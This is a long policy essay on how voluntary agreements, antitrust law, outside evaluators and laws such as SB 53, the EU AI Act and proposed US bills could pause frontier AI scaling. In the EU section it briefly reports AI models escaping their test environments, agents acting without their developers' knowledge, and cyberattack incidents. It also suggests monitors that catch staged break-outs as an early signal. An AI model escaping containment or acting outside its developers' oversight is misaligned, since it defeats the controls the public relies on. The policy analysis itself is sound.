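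The usual precedent for voluntary restraint comes from biology. In July 1974 a group of scientists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. Scientists at the Asilomar conference in California the following February agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment, but not to do the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the research it funded.

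Asilomar shows that competitors can stop without a law and restart under agreed conditions. But the moratorium lasted only about seven months, and the scientists who observed it risked losing credit for a discovery rather than losing a company. Many of them also depended on the same public funders. Homeland Security Newswire's article similarly says that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. In terms of the payoff table, the reward for continuing alone was much smaller in 1974.

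In the second version, developers sign a contract with each other to have an outsider test their models, to tell each other about failures, and to pause until they meet a safety threshold. They monitor each other, and an independent arbitrator settles disputes. Alternatively, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could require its members to make such a promise.

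Alaga and Schuett consider a contract better than public pressure but doubt that companies would sign one. Courts in many countries would also struggle to force a company to stop, though they could make it pay damages. A company could then pay the penalty and continue, so Alaga and Schuett suggest large penalties linked to revenue. This is the same condition as qF ≥ 1, since the prize for continuing also grows with the business. They also object to leaving a matter of public safety entirely to private parties.

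Alaga and Schuett are most hopeful about the third version, in which every company hires the same auditor. The auditor runs the same tests on all their models, tells the other companies when a model fails, and decides when they may restart. This deals with the reporting problem, because the company with the dangerous model no longer controls whether the others find out. It also requires no new law, and they think it comes close to the best balance between what is desirable and what is feasible.

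But the shared auditor would have enormous power, since one disputed judgement could cost companies billions of dollars. Companies would probably accept such an auditor only if the tests were objective and their main competitors took part. Some tests are also dangerous, because the auditor has to bring out the ability it is worried about. If companies could instead choose among several auditors, those auditors might set different thresholds, and a company could pick the most lenient. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed a partial solution for future regulation, in which a system would rate evaluators and assign them to companies.

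The fourth version legally requires developers to test and pause. A regulator alerts other developers after a failed test, supervises the investigation and decides when work resumes, with advice from the auditor. Alaga and Schuett think this version would bring the highest compliance. It is also the only one in which somebody with a democratic mandate takes part in the decision. They want governments to adopt it eventually, but they worry that laws take time, that companies will lobby for weak ones, and that a government friendly to the industry may not enforce them.

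### When an agreement to stop is illegal

Two developers that both gain by agreeing to hold back their products would look like a cartel to a competition lawyer. A cartel gains by charging customers more, while developers in a safety pause gain by avoiding a harm, but US law makes it hard to argue this distinction in court.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever the reasons for them. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output. It says companies face less legal risk if they invest in safety research together but each set their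 own timetable.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In 1978 an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding was needed because price competition would endanger public safety, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who can sue regardless of what the federal government decides.

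The legal risk differs among the four versions. Felstead sees little risk in purely voluntary pauses, because there is no agreement to challenge, and the most risk in a formal contract between developers. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market. Alaga and Schuett had been more hopeful that contracts with a third party would avoid the problem, though they stressed they were not antitrust experts. The problem mostly disappears if a law requires the pause, because developers would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with each other.

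Felstead also points out that the features that make an agreement effective, such as firm commitments, a duty to notify, checks and penalties, also help prove that an illegal agreement exists. In terms of the game, companies can't easily raise q and F together without creating evidence against themselves. European law raises the same difficulty, since it also prohibits anticompetitive agreements between companies.

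Companies that want more certainty about antitrust risk have a few options, but none clearly covers a pause. A US law on joint research, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, offers partial protection. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust problems, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this a useful model for sharing warnings about AI. It adds that the agencies' statement doesn't necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. A company can also describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a "business review letter", which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan.

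AI companies have asked for more than this. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson replied that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning a way for leading companies to keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law was flexible enough and offered a meeting to any company with a concern.

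Most of the specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted the agencies to publish guidance. One doubted that the agencies could lawfully weigh safety against lost competition, given the engineers' case. If that is right, guidance could reassure companies about exchanging safety information but could not make a joint halt legally safe. Congress has considered a narrower measure. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let companies share data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. The bill was reportedly included in a defence act in September. As described, it would not cover an agreement to slow down.

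Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption to address AI safety. His colleague Chris Lehane then disclosed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, and compared this to how competing aviation companies cooperate on safety.

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's September essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They cite his remark that some conversations would need a waiver as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk.

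Altman is probably right about exchanging safety information and about each company tightening its own rules. Relying on his view is much riskier for a joint limit on capabilities. If competitors agreed to the shared thresholds OpenAI proposed on 30 November and promised each other not to cross them, they would be close to the formal agreement that Felstead considers riskiest. Companies that want to reduce that risk could follow Alaga and Schuett's advice to commit independently, without discussing their plans, and to let an auditor pass on news of a failed test. They would then lose some of the assurance that a joint pause depends on.

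### What 1,386 employees agreed on

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Its 1,386 signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines. The signatories warned that automated AI research could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

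The statement is a request for the means to slow down. It includes no trigger and no call to use them yet, which helps explain how so many people could sign it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow the race because nobody is willing to stop alone. But in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google describes deliberate pacing as extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

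The signatories also disagreed about who should act first. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thought the effort would work only if it was international and warned that doing it badly could make things worse.

Schulman valued the statement because it helps create common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. That knowledge makes no difference in the first game, but it helps in the second, where each company will pause if it expects the others to. A company that knows its rivals' chief scientists are worried has more reason to believe those rivals would stop.

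### Evaluators inside the companies

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at global coordination. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei called the first step the key one for checking whether companies keep any promise about pace, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In the payoff table, evaluators raise q for both secret training and hidden test results.

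Anthropic began giving METR this access in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels. Evaluators at the first level investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those at the second see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can redact some details. METR is at the third level, with publication rights similar to those at the second. It also has office space, company hardware, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction.

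Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the first level of access and has been reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator and mentions early discussions with Hugging Face.

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge from September, and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise.

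METR now works with both companies. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett named it, under its old name, as apparently the only organisation able to act as a shared auditor, but it still lacks the powers their scheme requires. Nobody has announced an arrangement under which METR would tell OpenAI to stop because an Anthropic model had failed a test, or decide when either company could restart. In the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution says outside audits will remain "company-controlled" until companies decide on and publish the measures they are committing to.

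### A standards body without a government

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a joint organisation, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). The companies hoped to launch the organisation by early 2027, according to a report from The Information cited in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). They first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support in the Trump administration.

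Some functions of the AI safety body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would be useful for a coordinated pause, though none of those reported includes stopping a company. A Chinese news report, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists support for outside testing before release, rules for reporting safety incidents, and certification of auditors. The body would also work out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made. Members of the working group had not decided whether it should run tests itself, partly because a government centre already does so.

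The companies modelled their proposed body on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. FINRA's power comes largely from the law. Most brokers that deal with the public have to belong to it, so expulsion can put a firm out of business, and a federal agency supervises its work. An AI developer, however, could leave a purely private body and stay in business. As of late September, the planners had not said how their body would enforce its standards.

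### Who is outside, and how many holdouts a pause can bear

Meta is the most important American company outside the plan. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, but his company, SpaceXAI, is not among the three founders. The working group didn't expect to cover many makers of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) at first, although its standards could apply to them once their models were capable enough. Chinese developers are also outside the plan.

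The earlier cost-loss rule offers one way to judge how many companies can refuse to join a pause before it stops being worthwhile. Under that rule, a three-month pause was justified once the probability of harm exceeded 0.2 percent. Suppose five companies each account for a fifth of the risk, and those that don't pause continue at the same speed.

| Companies that don't pause | Share of the risk a pause removes | Probability of harm above which it is worthwhile |
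|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.20% |
| 1 | 80% | 0.25% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.33% |
| 3 | 40% | 0.50% |
| 4 | 20% | 1.00% |

If the probability of harm is 0.3 percent, the pause can withstand one holdout but not two. This calculation is optimistic because holdouts would also win customers and staff from the companies that stopped, and some of those companies might then abandon the pause.

How far behind the holdouts are matters as much as their number. A pause can tolerate companies whose models won't reach the dangerous level before it ends. If a holdout's best model has a time horizon of h hours, the trigger is at H hours, and horizons double every d months, the holdout reaches the trigger after

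d × log₂(H/h) months

With the earlier trigger of 24 hours and a doubling time of four months, a company at 12 hours reaches the trigger in four months and one at 3 hours reaches it in a year. Either company could therefore keep scaling through a three-month pause without reaching the trigger, but only the second could do so through a six-month pause. If a company that refuses to pause is already at the trigger, as the leading companies' closest rivals may well be, even a short pause leaves that company working at the dangerous level.

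Open-weight developers can shorten the time other developers need to reach the trigger. Once one of them publishes a model just below it, every other developer can build on that model instead of its own weaker one, and the copies can't be recalled if developers later pause.

Companies that pause can't easily force the others to join. Alaga and Schuett suggest that cloud providers could write pauses into their terms of service and restrict computing power during a pause. But they advise companies not to retaliate against those that stay out, because retaliation would increase the antitrust risk. If a group of leading companies agreed to cut off a smaller rival's computing power, that rival would have a strong case in court.

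### Are the leaders protecting themselves?

Critics suspect that the leading companies want coordination mainly because it would protect their position. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote in a post that if they didn't, it would show that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

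The suspicion has a basis in history. A Chamber of Commerce specialist pointed out that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Safety rules can also favour large companies unintentionally, because a safety case or a secure data centre takes up a much larger share of a 30-employee company's budget than of Google's.

Amodei answers that rules should apply to the most capable models and spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier, an argument Lawfare notes he makes repeatedly. Leading companies have also delayed work voluntarily since Sacks's challenge. OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models for 11 days in September, though after an accident, and Anthropic has postponed its next large training run. These delays make the charge less convincing but don't disprove it, since a company could accept a short delay in exchange for lasting protection.

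Whether a pause favors the leading developers depends more on its design than on anyone's motives. A freeze on all frontier training would keep every company in its current position, which benefits whoever is ahead. An evaluation-triggered pause stops only models at or near the dangerous level, so companies further behind can keep working and narrow the gap, at least until they reach the same threshold. The leaders could still gain an advantage if they controlled the tests or decided who could restart. Smaller developers would therefore have good reason to insist on an auditor that the leaders don't choose, the same threshold for every model, and seats on any body that sets the threshold.

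## What laws can require and enforce

A law can bind developers that refuse to join a pause, and a developer that stops because the law requires it is not conspiring with its rivals. A law's effect depends on whether it requires a halt after a given test result, what work must stop, who decides, and what penalty a company faces for continuing. American state laws mostly require a company to publish a safety policy and follow it. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting officials take a dangerous model off the market. They have not yet used that power, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers models that are still being tested.

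### A duty to follow one's own policy

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes the thresholds the company uses to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and how the company reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

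SB 53 does not set a level of ability at which developers must stop work on a model. If a company promises in its framework to stop training a model that crosses a threshold, it breaks the law by continuing, but if it promises only to consider stopping, it can legally continue after doing so. Two companies could therefore train equally dangerous models and only the one that made the firmer promise would be breaking the law, which gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

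A company can also avoid being bound by a firm promise. It may revise its framework, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, or it may put the promise in a document outside the framework. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Two months later it dropped the pledge to pause from the voluntary policy, and California probably could not have enforced that pledge.

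The penalty is also small. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, while the three-month pause in the earlier cost-loss example cost the company $2 billion. A company that weighed only the fine would keep scaling even if it were certain to be caught.

In an early dispute under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with High hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it had complied. The argument has to be about what OpenAI promised because the state has no standard of its own for when a model is too dangerous to release.

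New York came closer to such a standard. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after negotiating changes that removed this prohibition and brought the rest close to California's law. California's governor had vetoed a bill with a similar prohibition, SB 1047, in 2024. From January 2027, New York can fine developers who violate the signed act up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

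Even under the dropped prohibition, the company would have been the first to decide whether the risk was unreasonable. A court would have ruled on that only after the attorney general sued, probably once the model was on sale.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes SB 53, RAISE and Illinois' SB 315, which passed in early 2026, as transparency laws. Anthropic supported all three because lawmakers did not yet know what form the dangers would take, and disclosure would give them evidence for stricter rules later. By June 2026, he thought that stage was over.

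As first written, California's 2025 bill SB 813 would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have given a developer a defence in lawsuits over injury or damage the model caused. A developer whose model failed a test would have lost that defence but would not have had to pause. For a company that expects large lawsuits, this could be a stronger incentive than a $1 million fine, but a company that expects to win the race, or doubts that a catastrophe will happen, could choose to go without the certificate.

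### What the EU can stop

Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models must evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a guide to meeting these duties, specifies when a developer has to stop, which the Act itself does not. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary, and developers may show compliance with the Act in other ways. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, while Meta refused.

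A signatory first defines tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable, depend on what the model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. The signatory then decides which tiers are acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for improvements after the test, testers who fail to bring out the model's full ability, and safeguards that people get around.

If the risk is unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the signatory must reduce it to an acceptable level before continuing to develop, sell or use the model. Depending on the case, the signatory must keep the model off the market, restrict it or recall it. It must then improve its safeguards and repeat the whole assessment.

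This is effectively an evaluation-triggered pause, and it covers development as well as release. Its main weakness is that each signatory decides how much risk is acceptable. The company must, however, justify that decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules. The report must include the safety margins, the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and an account of how the company decided to go ahead. Officials can check this far more easily than a promise to act "as appropriate". But the report is due before the model goes on the market, and by then the company may have been using the model internally for months.

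The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 93*, it may request that a developer reduce a systemic risk if its own evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern. It may also request that the developer restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a company that ignores a request up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. If a company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding, so an offer to pause could become a legal obligation.

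For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion. That is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation, but less than the $2 billion the pause cost in the example. Losing the European market could cost the company more than the fine.

### Models that are still in testing

None of the measures in Article 93 is an explicit order to stop training, and the Commission might not apply the Act that early. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official answered that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers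 contest the Act's reach.

On the official's reading, the Commission could act after a model escapes but not after an alarming test result, which is what a pause rule is meant to address. If a company finds partway through training that its model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and it has signed the code, it has promised not to proceed with development until the risk is acceptable. It is unclear whether the Commission could enforce that promise before the model leaves the laboratory, though the first case could settle the question.

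There may soon be a case under the EU AI Act. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August, three weeks after the AI Office's powers took effect. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them five days later. One set covered security, outside testing, and how developers monitor their models once they are on sale. Another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

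In early November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the models that had escaped from testing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists this questioning among the month's main developments. *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (ECO, 2026) reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. When they don't, a regulator that depends on their incident reports won't know either.

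Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports, citing Bloomberg, that formal cases against both companies could open in December or January. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions for research. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was studying the answers. It has not announced a fine or a recall. Virkkunen mentioned that several American states were also investigating.

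### The White House Accord

The United States has no federal law of this kind. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government could examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.

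Trump and six AI companies signed a safety accord with four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not hack other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently, and a committee of independent board members oversees the other three layers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the agreement creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

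The commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* include no capability threshold and no duty to stop. Companies must see that problems are "remediated", but they may keep training while fixing them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor and no testing method. An auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring works as intended without judging whether the monitored model is too dangerous to build.

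CNA reports that the White House announced deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce how they will introduce controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same day. These deadlines make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has an auditor. A company without one will face embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure.

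The accord could become more important later. It states that it may make sense to turn these steps into law. If that happened, the companies would already have auditors and reporting lines that a legal trigger could use.

### Proposals with power to block a model

A 2025 bill from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require federal testing of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request or face steep daily fines. A developer would have to take part in the tests to release a model, but would not have to pass them.

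Amodei's June plan would let the government block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Qualified outsiders would test each frontier model for risks in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Amodei compares these models to aircraft, which have to pass technical tests before anybody may sell them.

The accompanying framework from Anthropic (2026) would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The financial condition exempts small companies that train one large model. It also partly addresses the concern that a compute threshold goes out of date, because a company with a huge research budget is easy to identify however efficiently it trains. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued on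 similar grounds for regulating the few largest developers, five to ten firms in the United States.

An agency could act if a company failed to complete or publish a required assessment, if its evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards working. The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the company fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict models already in use.

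Anthropic also offers lawmakers ways to limit the agency. They could require it to go to court for every remedy, with a faster procedure for imminent dangers. They could also bar it from acting on its own view of the risk. The second limit would protect companies from a hostile official, but it would leave the agency unable to act if the evaluator made a mistake. For example, if an evaluator cleared a model and the agency's own biologists then discovered that it could design a dangerous virus, the agency would have no violation to act on, because every assessment would be complete and favourable. A better compromise would let the agency order a second evaluation and delay the release until it is done.

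The June plan blocks only release, while Amodei's November principles also cover training and use inside the company. According to Diario TI, companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and regulators could block these steps if the risk was unacceptable. A waiting period would slow the use of new models to build their successors. A qualified agency, perhaps the federal centre that tests AI models, would set capability thresholds and block the training or release of models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety. WPXI quotes Amodei as wanting "rigorous, mandatory testing" by the government or organisations it licenses.

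Amodei gives no values for the thresholds and does not define a matching improvement. One possible definition comes from the earlier formula for catastrophic risk, n × s. If a model doubles s, each attacker's chance of success, its safeguards must halve n, the number of serious attackers who get through, to keep the risk the same. The agency could demand evidence of this, such as a filter that lets through half as many staged attacks. Loss of control has no such formula, so the agency would have to rely on a safety case.

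Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. Common Dreams reports his objection that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. In the essay, Amodei instead wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz quotes him as adding that a company that obeys the rules should still be liable for harm it causes by carelessness. Bullock suggests writing the bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

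The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

| Proposal | What would trigger a halt | What would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Refusing to take part in federal testing | Release |
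| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | A missing or inadequate assessment, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Release of further models and, in extreme cases, use of existing ones |
| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | An unacceptable risk, or crossing a capability threshold without better safeguards | Training, internal use or release |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | Passing the act | Advanced AI development |

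The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would begin without a test, so failed or inconclusive tests could not delay it. It would end when Congress passed comprehensive rules, whether or not anyone had shown that AI had become safer. The permanent ban needs a test, because somebody has to decide when a model surpasses people. That decision depends on which abilities count, as it does for OpenAI's proposed limit on how far AI may exceed people. If the definition required AI to be better than people at everything, the ban might come too late to prevent a catastrophe caused by a model that was superhuman only at hacking.

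None of these proposals is likely to become law soon. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November. If every Democrat backed a bill, four Republican senators could get it past a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks narrower measures could get that many votes, such as a rule that companies must stop China from stealing their model weights before they train more powerful models. Congress might accept this rule on national security grounds, and it would pause scaling until companies met the security requirement.

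### A legal trigger that already exists

American bank regulators have worked with a measured trigger for more than three decades. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, they often let insolvent lenders stay open, hoping they would recover, and the losses grew. In 1991 Congress took away much of that discretion with a rule called prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to intervene when a bank's capital falls below set levels.

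A bank's capital is its assets minus its debts, and it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer do. Regulators use several capital ratios. The table shows the simplest, the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total assets. The last category uses a slightly different measure, tangible equity.

| Category | Ratio | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | At least 5% | No restrictions under the rule |
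| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | Limits on some kinds of deposit |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | No dividends, limits on growth, and a plan to restore capital, normally within 45 days |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Stronger measures, such as a forced sale of shares or the replacement of managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | Closure or a government takeover within 90 days, unless regulators document why another course is better |

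This design for bank regulation has features that AI proposals lack. Its thresholds are numerical, and every bank has to report the relevant figures on a schedule. The measures get tougher in steps, so regulators have options between doing nothing and closing the bank. At the lowest threshold, regulators have to justify leaving a bank open rather than closing it.

Official reviews found that the rule still took effect too late. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined it in 2011, after hundreds of banks had failed in the financial crisis. Regulators had generally followed the required steps, but every bank that came under the rule for lack of capital and then failed caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund. Capital falls only after a bank admits that its loans have gone bad, and by then the bank may be beyond saving. Examiners had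 often noticed risky lending earlier, but the rule did not yet require them to act, and their responses were inconsistent. The GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, such as the quality of a bank's loans or its supply of cash.

A hypothetical bank illustrates the delay. It has $100 billion in assets and $6 billion in capital, and its 6 percent ratio makes it well capitalised. It then admits that $4.5 billion of its loans will never be repaid. Its assets fall to $95.5 billion and its capital to $1.5 billion, which lowers the ratio to 1.6 percent. The bank falls from the top category to the bottom one in a single report, so the requirements for the categories in between never apply.

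Regulators had still not added such triggers when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. On paper, the bank was well capitalised until the end. It had lost about $15 billion on bonds but did not have to subtract those losses from its capital because it planned to hold the bonds until they matured. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next day. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. In 2024, the GAO asked Congress to consider requiring triggers that do not depend on capital.

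AI developers could produce a similar failure. If a company tests its models twice a year, they can go from well below a threshold to well above it between tests, as the hypothetical bank did. If the company decides how to score cheating or when an evaluation is complete, it has the kind of latitude that let Silicon Valley Bank leave out its losses. The remedy the GAO proposed for banks also fits AI. A law could combine the main capability threshold with earlier signals, such as a jump in the speed of AI research, a sharp fall in perplexity, or a monitor that has stopped catching staged break-outs.

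A graded version for AI might give the developer 45 days after the first signal to submit a plan for its safeguards. After the second, the developer could not use the model to build a successor. If the model crossed the capability threshold, training would stop unless the agency published its reasons for letting it continue. This last step matters most, because the savings and loan crisis showed that officials put off closures as readily as managers do.

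A trigger for pausing AI scaling would need a wider safety margin than the capital-ratio trigger in banking. No test of a model's dangerous abilities is as well understood as a bank's capital ratio, which is a sound measure of something specific even when it arrives late. Deposit insurance also limits the damage to ordinary customers when bank regulators are slow, whereas nobody insures the public against a stolen model.

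### Capture, capacity and China

When Anthropic published its June plan, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The framework's size conditions address the simplest form of this worry, since companies below them have no new duties. A subtler form remains because the agency will need experts, and most people who understand frontier models work for the companies it regulates, used to, or hope to. These experts may come to regard the industry's view of acceptable risk as normal, even if no one bribes them.

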